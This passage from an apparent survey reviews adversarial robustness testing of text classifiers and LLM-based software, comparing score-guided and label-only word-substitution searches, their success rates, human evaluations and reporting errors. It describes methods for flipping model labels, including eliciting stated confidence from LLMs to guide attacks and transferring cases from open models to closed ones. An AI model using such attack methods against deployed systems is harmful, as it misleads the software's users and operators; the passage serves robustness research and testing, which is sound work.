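With a small query budget, hard-label testing would miss more failures. With 100 queries per text, LimeAttack succeeded against BERT on only 29.2% of short reviews. TextFooler reached 46.5% with an average of 51 queries, so it would probably be well ahead under the same limit, although Zhu and colleagues did not run that test. At least one of their published results is doubtful, because the PWWS figures for news items are identical to the last digit for two different models, which looks like a copying error.

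In a score-based attack, LimeAttack's method of ranking words worked about as well as ranking them by deleting each one in turn, but it changed more of the words in short reviews when attacking BERT (17.4%, compared with 16.3% for deletion). The more elaborate ranking is useful only when the tester has no scores.

Ni, Gong and Liu (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation*, went further and ran a single search method in both settings. It works as follows:

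1. Give every permitted substitute for a word the same probability.
2. Draw 100 altered texts at random, using these probabilities.
3. Rate each text by multiplying its semantic similarity to the original by a measure m of how well it misleads the model.
4. Keep roughly the better half, and set each substitute's new probability to its share among those texts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 50 times, then take the most probable word at each position.

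Only m depends on the setting. For a model with K classes,

with scores: m = min(1 − P(correct class), 1 − 1/K)

with labels only: m = 1 if the label has flipped, and 0 if it has not.

The upper limit in the first formula stops the search from changing the text's meaning to reduce the confidence further once the label has certainly flipped. In the toy classifier, "a clever and stirring film" gets an m of 0.332 with scores and "a clever and moving picture" gets 0.119, so the search shifts toward "stirring". With labels only, both get zero, and if none of the 100 texts flips the label, the search has no signal to guide it.

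| Model and texts | Success with scores | Change rate | Success with labels only | Change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT type, news items | 98.0% | 11.0% | 36.9% | 7.7% |
| BERT type, SST-2 | 96.5% | 10.1% | 47.4% | 10.3% |
| BERT type, long film reviews | 100.0% | 5.6% | 76.0% | 4.5% |
| TextCNN, news items | 93.8% | 10.9% | 43.8% | 5.7% |
| TextCNN, SST-2 | 99.3% | 10.1% | 71.4% | 7.9% |
| TextCNN, long film reviews | 100.0% | 6.2% | 79.9% | 5.5% |

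Access to scores raised the success rate by 20 to 61 percentage points. In most rows the score-guided version also changed more words, and a stricter limit on changes might have lowered its success rate. But extra changes can't explain the 49-point gap in the second row, where the change rates are almost equal. Ni and colleagues don't report query counts, but both versions can draw at most 5,000 texts. On long film reviews, the score-guided version took 3.2 seconds per text and the version without scores took 4.8.

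Scores hardly mattered when Ni and colleagues ran a targeted attack, in which the tester wants one particular wrong class, on a dataset of texts labelled by emotion. The success rate was 35.7% with scores and 34.2% without for the BERT-type model, and 63.2% and 60.7% for TextCNN. This is odd, because random changes should produce one chosen class less often than any wrong class, which ought to hurt a label-only search more. Ni and colleagues don't explain the result, and they give no untargeted results for this dataset, so readers can't tell whether the task or the texts made the difference. The 20 to 61 point benefit of scores was therefore found for one search method on three datasets, and it could be much smaller elsewhere.

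Test conditions can matter as much as scores do. Four research groups ran HLBB on AG News against BERT or a close relative, always with labels only:

| Study | Conditions | HLBB success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues | No query limit, 50 synonyms, up to 25% of words changed | 93.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | 2,000 queries, 4 synonyms, under 25% changed | 54.7% |
| Ni and colleagues | Query limit not given | 35.2% |
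| Zhu and colleagues | 100 queries, 50 synonyms, under 10% changed | 12.7% |

These rates differ by 81 points, so setting a hard-label method's success rate from one paper against a score-based method's from another is meaningless.

### Stopping at the first flip

Greedy score-guided methods usually stop as soon as the model's prediction changes and leave any unnecessary replacements in the text, while most hard-label methods go on to repair it. Comparing their final outputs therefore usually means comparing unrevised text with revised text.

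Hard-label methods go on to repair the text after changing the model's prediction, which score-based methods generally don't do. This probably explains much of the better text quality that hard-label papers report. On long film reviews, Yu and colleagues tested two score-based population methods and measured average similarities to the original text of 79.3% for the genetic algorithm and 81.8% for the particle swarm, compared with 82.3% to 85.8% for three hard-label methods. The score-based methods also introduced more grammatical errors.

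A tester with scores can also add a repair stage that undoes unnecessary changes. Ni and colleagues included one score-based method that does this, the Reversible Jump Attack. On news items, it changed 11.1% of the words and succeeded on 95.1% of the texts, while TextFooler changed 21.6% and succeeded on 89.3%. On film reviews, the two changed about the same share of words, so the benefit isn't general. A single pass of restoration needs only about one query per changed word.

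The hard-label objective also has a weakness. The search maximises similarity as measured by a sentence encoder, so it will favour word replacements that change the meaning of the text but barely lower the similarity score.

### What human readers make of the test cases

A false alarm is a reported failure in which the edit changed the correct label, so the model was right to change its answer. Testers usually check for false alarms by asking people who don't know the original labels to label the altered texts, then counting how often their labels match the originals.

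| Study | Texts | Readers who chose the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues | Long film reviews | HLBB 96% |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | Sentence pairs | HLBB 92% |
| Liu and colleagues | Long film reviews | HLBB 84.4%, LeapAttack 85.0%, TextHoaxer 85.4%, HQA-Attack 88.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Short film reviews | HLBB 82.6%, LeapAttack 84.0%, TextHoaxer 84.8%, HQA-Attack 87.4% |
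| Yu and colleagues | Short film reviews | HLBB 79.0%, TextHoaxer 81.5%, TextHacker 84.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Short film reviews | LimeAttack 76.7% |

Of the four groups, only Zhu and colleagues report how often readers agreed with the official labels of unaltered reviews, which was 81.2% of the time. Nearly one short review in five is ambiguous enough for readers to disagree with its label before any edits. The edits lowered agreement by 4.5 points to 76.7%, a much smaller effect than the 76.7% alone suggests. The other groups don't report this baseline, so their figures give only a rough upper limit on the share of false alarms. For example, the 82.6% for HLBB does not imply a false-alarm rate of 17.4%.

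The evaluations were also small. Yu and colleagues showed 20 reviews per method to 20 volunteers, so a single review that everyone read differently would move the result by five points, almost as much as the 5.5-point gap between HLBB and TextHacker. Liu and colleagues used 50 originals per dataset and ten volunteers. HLBB's agreement on long reviews was 96% in its own paper and 84.4% in theirs, which could reflect the readers, the choice of texts or the smaller query budget. In each study, the researchers who ran the evaluation had designed the method that came out best.

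The closest equivalent for score-based methods is Alzantot and colleagues' test on long reviews, in which 92.3% of raters' answers matched the original sentiment. That is between the two results for HLBB. None of these studies had the same people judge texts from both settings, so there is no good evidence that either setting produces more false alarms.

Judgements of meaning are even harder to compare. Readers gave LimeAttack's texts an average of 4.5 out of 5 for similarity to the original, while TextFooler's averaged 3.28 in Morris and colleagues' study. Zhu and colleagues' LimeAttack tests allowed changes to only 10% of the words, whereas TextFooler changed 16.7% on short reviews in its original tests. The tighter limit could account for much of the difference.

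### Changed meanings in published examples

The examples printed in papers are presumably among the better ones, and some of them are good tests. One LimeAttack example replaces "astounding" with "staggering" in a sentence that praises a film's acting, costumes and music. The praise is just as strong, but BERT misclassified the new sentence. HLBB found a similar failure by using "stupendous" in the same sentence.

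Some adversarial examples are false alarms because the word substitution changes the correct answer. In one of Maheshwary and colleagues' sentence pairs, the first sentence says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the second says that a 90-minute journey could lead to larger ski resorts. HLBB replaced "ski" with "skating" in the second sentence only. BERT's prediction changed from "entailment" to "neutral", which is correct because a statement about ski resorts implies nothing about skating resorts.

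In another of their examples, HLBB replaced "necessarily" with "definitely" in the one-line film review "It's weird, wonderful, and not necessarily for kids", and BERT's label changed from negative to positive. "Not definitely for kids" is awkward English, and a hurried reader could take it for "definitely not for kids". The original label is a bigger problem, because most people would probably consider a review that calls a film "wonderful" favourable. BERT may therefore have been wrong before the edit and right after it.

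A third group of examples keeps the correct label but no longer makes sense. HLBB and TextHoaxer both replaced "heroine" in "the long suffering heroine" with "smack", presumably because the embeddings treat "heroine" as the drug. TextHoaxer also turned a security "firm" into a security "resolute", using the wrong sense of the word. BERT then classified that story, which was about a mobile phone virus, as sports. No reader would make that mistake, so it is a real failure in a narrow sense, but customers are unlikely to type such a sentence. Whether it counts depends on the purpose of the test. An attacker might not mind sending nonsense, but a developer who wants to know how the software handles ordinary wording learns little from it.

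Score-guided testing has the same problem. *ABFS* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a score-guided method for testing LLM-based software, opens with an example from financial news. Rising stock markets are "boosting" investor optimism in the original sentence and "dampening" it in the altered one, which also has characters deleted and special symbols added. ChatGPT's answer changed from positive, with a stated confidence of 95%, to negative, with 70%. Xiao and colleagues call this a misclassification that could lead investors to sell without reason. But "dampening" is close to the opposite of "boosting", so the altered item could fairly count as negative news.

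They concede that the techniques in this example "contradict the core objective of robustness testing", which is to leave the meaning unchanged. They don't present it as a result of their own method, which takes synonyms from WordNet, where antonyms are linked separately. But they measure the quality of their test cases by change rate and perplexity, which they prefer to human evaluation because these are easier to reproduce, and neither measure would catch the mistake. Replacing "boosting" with "dampening" changes one word and leaves a fluent sentence, so it would score well on both, and an automated report would list it as a natural test case that exposed a fault.

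## Confidence-guided testing of software built on large language models

An LLM that returns only text can still provide a soft label if the tester asks it to write a confidence score beside its answer. Score-guided searches then work on it much as they do on an ordinary classifier. In the AORTA experiments, a new search guided by these scores flipped the labels of five LLMs on about 81% of texts, compared with 68% for the best older method. The experiments did not include a label-only search. *Confidence Elicitation* reports a comparison in which a confidence-guided attack succeeded more often than label-only attacks, but the label-only attacks stopped after very few queries on most texts.

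### Three ways to get a score

An LLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A tester who can see these probabilities needs only one query to measure the model's confidence in a label. If the model gives "positive" 0.72 and "negative" 0.18 as the label, rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives 0.80 for "positive". Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities. *Confidence Elicitation* adds that the probabilities mainly measure confidence in the wording. A model that is confident a review is favourable may still divide its probability among several ways of saying so.

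The tester can instead ask the same question many times with some randomness switched on and count the answers. If 17 of 20 answers are "positive", the score is 0.85. This works on any text interface, but the score moves in steps of 0.05, and chance alone shifts it by about 0.08 from one batch of 20 to the next. The tester would miss a synonym that lowers the true probability by 0.02. A search that needs 450 scores would also take 9,000 queries. *Confidence Elicitation* rejected this approach as impractical because it needs so many queries, although the scores were about as good as stated ones.

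For a tester who sees only text but controls the prompt, asking the model to state its confidence is the option that takes the fewest resources. The model can write a number or pick from a list of words such as "High" and "Low".

| Source of the score | What the tester needs | Queries per text | Smallest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities | 1 | Very small |
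| Answer frequencies | Text output with random sampling | 20 in the example | 0.05 |
| Stated confidence | Text output and control of the prompt | 1 or 2 | 0.001 in AORTA's format |

A model's confidence score can guide a search if the score tends to fall as the text gets closer to a label flip. The difference between 0.912 and 0.913 may not be meaningful, even if the model writes three decimals.

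### Stated confidence against labels alone

The attack in *Confidence Elicitation* uses two prompts for each text. The first asks for several guesses at the label, 20 for reviews and news items. The second shows the model its guesses and asks how confident it is in each, on a five-word scale from "Highest" to "Lowest". Each guess earns its class one point, plus five for "Highest", four for "High" and so on down to one for "Lowest". If α_c is the total for class c, the score is

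μ_c = α_c / Σⱼ αⱼ.

Suppose the model guesses "positive" three times, with "Highest", "High" and "Medium" confidence, and "negative" once, with "Low". The totals are 15 and 3, so the score for "positive" is 15/18, or 0.83. (The method also adds a small constant, which this example leaves out.)

The search picks up to five words at random and tries synonyms for each. It keeps a replacement that lowers the score of the current label and otherwise moves on to the next word. The researchers ran it on 500 texts per dataset and required each altered text to have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original. They compared it with two hard-label methods, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, on two small open models. The third dataset, StrategyQA, consists of yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning.

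| Model and texts | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | With stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, film-review sentences | 8.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, news items | 19.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, StrategyQA | 24.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B, film-review sentences | 16.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B, news items | 26.4% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B, StrategyQA | 26.2% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

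The confidence-guided attack had the highest success rate in all six rows. Its successful attacks also needed fewer queries, averaging 26 on film-review sentences against Llama 3, compared with 83 for SSPAttack and 171 for TextHoaxer. These counts seem to treat each text as one query, so the guided attack probably used about twice as many prompts as queries.

Over all attacks, including failed ones, SSPAttack averaged 11 queries on those sentences, half as many as the guided attack. The two averages imply that its failed attempts used three or four queries each, and the same holds for the other five rows. TextHoaxer's failed attempts used about five to twelve. Both methods begin by replacing many words at random, which nearly always flipped BERT's label, and they evidently stopped when this didn't work on an LLM. A version that kept drawing new random starts might have succeeded more often.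 The experiment supports using stated confidence as a guide, but it doesn't measure the benefit for an equal number of queries.

Other tests in the paper give better evidence that the scores carry information. Ranking words by how much the stated confidence fell when each was deleted raised the success rate on film-review sentences with Llama 3 from 19.7% to 28.3%, and it helped in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The kind of score also matters, since the success rate on StrategyQA fell from 45.7% to 25.9% when the model was asked for one guess and a number between 0 and 1, probably because the number changed too rarely to guide the search.

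Most of these attacks ran with the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, close to zero. At a temperature of 0.7, the guided attack's success rate on news items with Mistral rose from 38.3% to 78.4%, while SSPAttack's fell from 20.0% to 10.8%. Some of that rise is probably luck, because at this temperature the model sometimes gives a wrong label regardless of the edit, and an attack that tries many texts is more likely to encounter one. Testers using such a setting should submit each apparent failure several times before recording it.

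The researchers also attacked GPT-4o, a closed model, through its API. The guided attack succeeded on 14.6% of film-review sentences, compared with 5.3% for SSPAttack, on 9.2% of news items, compared with 1.1%, and on 29.7% of StrategyQA questions, compared with 20.0%. The samples were small, and SSPAttack's 1.1% is one news item out of 88. When the guided attack had more synonyms to choose from, was allowed to change more words and used deletion ranking, its success rates were 28.4%, 14.8% and 36.8%, respectively.

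One printed test case changes "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women". The stated score for "negative" rose from 0.13 to 0.33 after the first replacement and to 0.78 after the second. The search followed the score correctly, but it produced a sentence that few customers would write.

### How AORTA sets up a test

The AORTA framework that Xiao and colleagues built has the same four parts as TextAttack. The largest change is in the goal function. An LLM receives a prompt P and a text x together, and AORTA allows changes to both:

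minimise L( f([P, x] + δ), y ) over all permitted changes δ,

where f is the model under test, y is the correct label and L is the confidence that the model states for y. The perturbation part offers synonyms, easily confused words, edits to characters, back-translation (translating a text into another language and back) and templates. The constraints include stop-word filtering, part-of-speech checks, a list of forbidden words and limits on the number of changes. The fourth part is the search method, which a tester can exchange by editing one line of code.

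The prompt for film reviews, which gives the model a role and names the two labels, is about 80 words long, roughly four times the length of an average review. Most of the words in the combined input are therefore instructions. In the paper's opening example, ChatGPT's label for a financial text changed from negative (91% confidence) to positive (96%) after "want" was replaced with "hope" and "debates" with "discussions". The standard prompt begins "I want you to act as", so the change to "want" was probably made in the prompt.

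The published change rates also make sense only as percentages of the whole input, including the prompt. Replacing one word in a 20-word review changes 5% of the review, yet the new search method averaged 1.1% on such reviews with one of the models. In a combined input of about 100 words, 1.1% is about one word. Counting the prompt's words explains much of why these rates are far smaller than the ones for BERT in earlier experiments.

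Testing the whole input makes sense for a developer, who chooses the wording of the prompt and needs to know if a harmless rewording would change the results. A customer who submits a review can't edit the prompt, so failures caused by changes to the prompt have little bearing on outside attacks. Xiao and colleagues don't report these failures separately. They also don't describe any rule that protects the label names or the format instructions, and replacing one of those words could change the model's task.

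### Adaptive Beam Search

The search method that Xiao and colleagues added to AORTA is Adaptive Beam Search (ABS). A beam search keeps several altered texts at each step and drops the rest. ABS works as follows:

1. Join the prompt and the text, replace each word in turn with an "unknown" marker, and record the fall Sᵢ in the confidence for the correct label.
2. Take the most important word that is still untried, and replace it with each of its WordNet synonyms in every text in the beam.
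3. Query the model with all the new texts, and stop if one of them flips the label.
4. Otherwise keep the b texts with the lowest confidence in the correct label.
5. If the best text from any earlier round beats the worst one in the beam, put it back in that place.

The importance formula looks like the one in PWWS:

importance(wᵢ) = [exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)] · Sᵢ.

ABS uses Sᵢ a second time in place of the fall in confidence that PWWS measures for the word's best synonym, so it needs one query per word. The fraction then doesn't affect how ABS ranks the words, because Sᵢ·exp(Sᵢ) increases with Sᵢ over the possible range of −1 to 1.

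The beam width b, the number of texts kept, depends on how well the last round went:

b = b_min + (b_max − b_min) · (1/n) · Σ I(sᵢ, sᵢ′).

Here n is the number of texts in the beam, and I equals 1 if the model's confidence in the correct label is lower for text sᵢ than for its predecessor sᵢ′, and 0 otherwise. The usual limits on the beam size are 1 and 6. With these limits, the search keeps five texts in the next round if four of five texts lowered the confidence, and one if none did.

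Xiao and colleagues argue that a wide beam fully exploits a productive area and that a narrow one saves queries elsewhere. They also write that a search should start wide, to avoid local optima, and narrow as it approaches a failure. The formula ignores both the round and the level of confidence, so it doesn't do this. It also leaves the fewest alternatives when the search has stalled and most needs them.

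Step 5, called backtracking, partly makes up for this. Without it, the search has to replace the current word in every text in the beam, even if every replacement raises the confidence. Putting the earlier best text back lets the search leave that word unchanged.

Beam search succeeds on the modified toy classifier where greedy search failed. Greedy search kept only "stirring" as a replacement for "moving", while a beam of width two also keeps "touching". When the search reaches "film", it tries "picture" in both texts, and "a clever and touching picture" flips the label at 0.154.

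### Results against older methods

Xiao and colleagues used three datasets: AG News, short film reviews, and Financial Phrasebank, which contains sentences from business news labelled by sentiment. They tested 1,000 texts in each experiment and averaged three runs. The five open models were Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B, InternLM2 20B, Yi 34B and Llama 2 70B, where the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. After preliminary runs, they compared ABS with only five of the 17 older methods in AORTA. They excluded the genetic and particle-swarm methods because these took more than 500 minutes per text.

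| Average success rate over five models | Financial news | AG News | Short film reviews | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 86.4% | 78.2% | 79.7% | 81.5% |
| PWWS | 79.4% | 54.9% | 70.3% | 68.2% |
| TextFooler | 80.0% | 51.9% | 64.8% | 65.5% |
| TextBugger | 75.8% | 49.5% | 60.2% | 61.8% |
| CheckList | 50.8% | 19.7% | 28.7% | 33.1% |
| StressTest | 42.5% | 13.5% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The paper's abstract reports an average success rate of 86.138% for ABS, but the paper's fifteen published success rates for ABS average 81.5%. The abstract's figure for PWWS, 68.177%, matches the published results, so ABS leads PWWS by 13.3 percentage points, not the 18 that the abstract implies.

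ABS had the highest success rate in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but its lead over the next best method ranged from 1.0 to 53.9 points. The largest lead was on AG News with Mistral, where ABS succeeded on 98.1% of texts and PWWS on 44.2%. ABS changed 9.1% of the words in these texts, around a dozen per input, while PWWS changed 3.8%. The only constraint described for ABS is stop-word filtering, so it could keep altering more of the text until the label flipped.

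Saving queries matters more with an LLM than with BERT because each query takes longer. ABS needed between 3.6 and 218.8 fewer queries per success than PWWS, depending on the model and dataset, though the abstract gives 218.8 as the average. On Llama 2 13B, ABS still used 358 to 454 queries and took 10 to 25 minutes per success. PWWS is easy to beat on query count because it tries every synonym before replacing anything. Xiao and colleagues don't compare query counts with TextFooler, which used far fewer queries than PWWS in tests on ordinary classifiers.

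They also removed the two additions to beam search, again on Llama 2 13B:

| Version | Financial news | AG News | Short film reviews | Queries, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search | 89.2% | 47.6% | 88.5% | 688 |
| With adaptive width | 92.4% | 52.5% | 90.0% | 471 |
| With backtracking | 94.2% | 66.5% | 91.8% | 728 |
| With both (ABS) | 96.4% | 74.6% | 94.4% | 454 |

Backtracking accounts for more of the increase in success rate, and adaptive width accounts for the reduction in queries. On AG News, plain beam search did about as well as PWWS (46.0%) and worse than TextFooler (58.3%). On these longer inputs, the search therefore had to be able to leave a word unchanged as well as keep several texts.

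Xiao and colleagues count grammatical errors to check the quality of the test cases, and ABS had the fewest, at 5.9 per test case. Many of its test cases change only one or two words, so a good part of those errors were probably already in the prompt or the original text. Xiao and colleagues give no count for unaltered inputs and did not ask human readers to check the labels.

Test cases found on one model often work on another. Between 82% and 88% of the cases that ABS found on Llama 2 70B also misled the 13B model, and between 52% and 76% of those found on the 13B model misled the 70B model. A tester could therefore generate cases on an open model that provides confidence scores and then try them on software that returns only labels.

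### The missing hard-label comparison

Xiao and colleagues say that soft-label testing can give "a more detailed understanding of software behavior" than hard-label testing. Their experiments can't test this, because none of the five older methods they compared with ABS is a hard-label search.

The six reported measures are success rate, change rate, perplexity, grammatical errors, time and number of queries. A tester could compute all six for a method that doesn't use confidence scores. The scores guide the search, but the results include no analysis of them, such as how close the texts whose predicted label didn't change came to the decision boundary. Developers would need such analysis to learn more from a soft-label test than which texts fail.

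LimeAttack would be a good comparison because it also ranks words and keeps several altered texts at each step, but chooses them by similarity instead of confidence. Running it on the same models, with the same synonyms and query budget, would show how much the stated confidence scores help. A second comparison, with HQA-Attack, would cover methods that start from a heavily altered text.

### A queue in place of a beam

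ABFS, another method from the same group, uses best-first search. It stores altered texts in a priority queue, which always returns the text for which the model has the lowest confidence in the correct label. The search removes that text from the queue, ranks its words by deleting each in turn, and tries synonyms for them. A new text joins the queue if it brings the confidence below the lowest value so far. When a series of changes stops lowering the confidence, the search may return to a text from many steps earlier.

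On the modified toy classifier, replacing "moving" puts "stirring" (confidence 0.668) and "touching" (0.818) in the queue. The search follows "stirring" first and reaches 0.622 with "picture", but can go no further. It then takes "touching" from the queue, tries "picture" and finds the failure. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, greedy search stalls at a confidence of 0.714, while best-first search reaches 0.497.

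The queue doesn't keep every alternative. Replacing only "film" gives 0.881, but the search has already reached 0.668 by replacing "stirring", so the text with "film" replaced never enters the queue. The search would still miss a failure that it could reach only through a weak first change.

ABFS also records how important each word was in earlier texts and adds the recent average to the word's current importance. This is meant to flip the label with fewer changes. Its average change rate was 1.0%, compared with 3.1% for ABS in the AORTA experiments, but its success rate on AG News was lower, at 64.3% against 78.2%.

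The ABFS abstract reports a much higher success rate, 98.064% on Llama 2 13B. The AORTA paper reports the same figure for ABS on Mistral 7B with AG News. Because the methods and models differ, this match to three decimals may be a copying error, so the average of 64.3% is safer to use.

### Translation and BASFuzz

Classification gives a search only a few labels to work with, while a translation can be wrong in many ways and by different amounts. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *BASFuzz*, therefore guide their search for translation failures with BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. With sequences of one to four words,

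BLEU = BP · (P₁ · P₂ · P₃ · P₄)^(1/4),

where Pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference, and equals 1 otherwise. The search tries to lower BLEU and records a failure when it drops below 0.2. It needs no confidence score, because the translated text itself shows whether a change made the output slightly worse or much worse. A tester who sees only text can thus have a graded signal without asking the model for one.

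BLEU measures meaning poorly, though. The *BASFuzz* paper opens with a contract clause in which permission to terminate became an obligation. Suppose that the reference reads "Under these conditions the party may end the contract without notice", and that the software outputs "must" instead of "may". The shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 4/8, which gives a BLEU of 0.70. The test would easily miss this serious error, and it could reject a correct translation that uses different words.

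The permitted changes add to the problem. Xiao and colleagues allow synonyms and also broader or narrower terms, such as "car" for "vehicle", but keep the original reference translation. BLEU therefore falls even when the software translates "car" correctly. They also list "German" among the words that can be changed in the instruction to translate a German sentence into English.

BASFuzz combines a beam with simulated annealing, a technique that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local optimum. A text that lowers BLEU relative to the original input always stays. One that raises it by an amount Δ stays with probability

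exp(−Δ/T), where T = 1 / (1 + 0.3 · ln(1 + t))

in round t. For Δ = 0.1, the probability is 0.90 at the start and still 0.83 after 20 rounds, so this step removes few candidates. The beam widens when the candidates' scores are more varied. In most rounds, the search also reserves a place for the best text found so far, much like backtracking in ABS.

On translations from Czech, German and Russian into English, BASFuzz succeeded on an average of 77.7% of texts across five models. MORPHEUS, an older method that changes word forms, succeeded on 72.4%, ABS on 62.9% and ABFS on 58.7%. BASFuzz changed 3.7% of the words, while MORPHEUS changed 17.4%. The 90.335% in the paper's abstract is the best single result, for German with Llama 3 70B.

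The choice of substitutes mattered about as much as the improvements to the search. On Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, using WordNet synonyms instead of BASFuzz's own selection lowered the success rate by 8.5 to 12.6 points, depending on the language. Replacing the improved search with plain beam search lowered it by 7.9 to 9.9 points. ABS uses WordNet, so its search may not explain all of its lower success rate on translation.

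### Results on newer models

Like ABS, BASFuzz uses confidence in the original label to guide its testing of classification. Xiao and colleagues ran it on the three AORTA datasets with newer models: Mistral 7B v0.3, Phi-4, InternLM2.5 20B, Yi 1.5 34B and Llama 3 70B. They also ran ABS and ABFS on the same datasets and models, which gives a second measurement of those methods.

| Average success rate on three datasets | Five models in the AORTA paper | Five newer models |
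|---|---|---|
| BASFuzz | Not tested | 78.3% |
| ABS | 81.5% | 73.3% |
| ABFS | Not tested | 71.2% |
| TextFooler | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| PWWS | 68.2% | 66.3% |

ABS's lead over TextFooler shrank from 15.9 points to 5.4. On AG News with Mistral, where ABS had been 53.9 points ahead of its nearest rival, it reached 66.9% and PWWS 68.5%. The newer version of the model may explain some of this, but a reversal this large suggests that the earlier result depended on details of the set-up. The older methods did about as well on the newer models as on the earlier ones, so these figures are no evidence that a year or so of progress had made the models harder to mislead.

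The success rates are much higher than the 18% to 46% in *Confidence Elicitation*, even for models of the same family. That attack could change only five words of the text, had to stay above a similarity threshold and couldn't change the prompt. The results therefore differ mostly because different changes counted as acceptable.

All of these models are old by late-2026 standards. The AORTA set dates from 2023 and early 2024, and the newest model in the later set, Phi-4, dates from December 2024. Their failure rates do not indicate those of current models, which may resist synonym changes better and state their confidence differently. Research on searching for failures in LLM applications has continued, with *STELLAR* (2026) in January and *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) in September. ABS, ABFS and the classification version of BASFuzz need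 only a label and a score in the reply, so a developer can run them on any current model that follows the output format.

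## What confidence scores reveal and when they mislead

A label flip proves that a model fails on one altered text. When no label flips, the labels don't show whether the model came close to failing. Confidence scores give some indication of this, and they also reveal high-confidence wrong answers. But a model whose scores are all close to 1 can look robust because the scores vary too little to guide a score-based search. The confidence scores that LLMs state in their answers are usually too high, and they change with the wording of the request.

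### Near misses and confident errors

Suppose that a tester submits fifty altered versions of a favourable review to two classifiers. Both give the original a 0.90 probability of being positive, and both label all fifty versions positive. A hard-label test can't tell the two apart, but their scores differ:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Lowest P(positive) | 0.55 | 0.89 |
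| Smallest margin | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| s at the start and at its lowest | 2.20, 0.20 | 2.20, 2.09 |

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. A has lost 91% of its distance from the decision boundary and B has lost 5%, measured by s as in the toy classifier. A developer with time to examine only one should choose A. With more than two classes, the top score alone doesn't show how close the label is to changing. A label with a score of 0.40 is close to changing if the runner-up has 0.39, but much less close if three other classes have 0.20 each.

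Scores also show which words a decision depends on, even when the label doesn't flip. "Stirring" is praise, yet it lowered the toy classifier's confidence by 0.232, and a developer could record that as a fault straight away. A hard-label tester learns about the word only when it contributes to a flip.

A high score does not guarantee robustness, though. In the greedy search on the toy classifier, confidence fell in two steps, so the tester had some warning before the flip. In the modified version, "touching" and "picture" lower the confidence mostly in combination, so the tester gets no such warning. Replacing "film" with "picture" leaves the confidence at 0.881, and replacing "moving" with "touching" as well drops it to 0.154. Classifier B could have a similar weakness that none of the fifty versions triggered.

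The score of the wrong class also matters after a flip. The toy classifier calls "a cunning and stirring film" negative with a confidence of 0.668, while BERT put the "vane site" story under business with 0.998. Staff who check every prediction below 0.7 will catch the first error and miss the second.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *中文对抗攻击下的ChatGPT鲁棒性评估* (an evaluation of ChatGPT's robustness to attacks in Chinese), score the robustness of soft-label models using the attack success rate and the proportion of altered texts that the model misclassified with high confidence. They treat ChatGPT as a hard-label model and use the success rate alone. They ran nine attacks based on word importance, and ChatGPT's robustness score was nearly 20% higher than that of a Chinese BERT, although the most effective attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time. If BERT's score included the penalty for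 confident errors and ChatGPT's did not, part of the gap may come from the formula.

### Directional tests

CheckList, one of the older methods in the AORTA experiments, includes a type of test that usually needs scores. In a directional test, the tester makes a change that should push the output one way, and checks that it doesn't move the other way. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), who present CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*, added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines. A model fails if its sentiment score then rises by more than 0.1. They tested three commercial services and two research models:

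| Share of tweets that failed | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive phrase added, score falls | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Negative phrase added, score rises | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

A complaint about an airline is negative both before and after someone adds an insult, so a comparison of labels would miss many of these failures. (The researchers ran the tests through the companies' paid APIs in November 2019, so all three services evidently returned some kind of score at that time.)

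For changes that should not affect the prediction, such as swapping one city for another, CheckList counts a failure only if the prediction changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. It therefore ignores trivial flips, such as a move from 0.52 to 0.48, which a hard-label test would count as a failure.

The same experiments show that a score near 1 doesn't mean strong sentiment. BERT and RoBERTa had been trained on only two labels, with no neutral class, so Ribeiro and colleagues treated a positive probability between 1/3 and 2/3 as "neutral". On short sentences with no sentiment, such as "The company is Australian", BERT's score fell outside that range 94.6% of the time and RoBERTa's 81.8%.

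### Choosing which texts to label

Scores are also useful before anyone has labelled the test texts. A company might have thousands of customer messages but only enough money to label a few hundred. If it starts with the messages with the lowest confidence scores, it should find the model's errors sooner.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, alongside a new method of their own called DuFP. They measured each ordering by the average percentage of faults detected. For N texts with M errors at positions TF₁ to TF_M in the list,

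APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + … + TF_M) / (N·M) + 1/(2N).

If a list of ten texts has errors in first and third place, the result is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20, or 0.85. A random order averages 0.5. The table gives the results for BERT on AG News and on DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes.

| Texts | Lowest confidence first | Smallest margin first | DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, original | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
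| AG News, with typos and wrong words | 0.732 | 0.730 | 0.748 |
| AG News, half of them attacked | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.765 |
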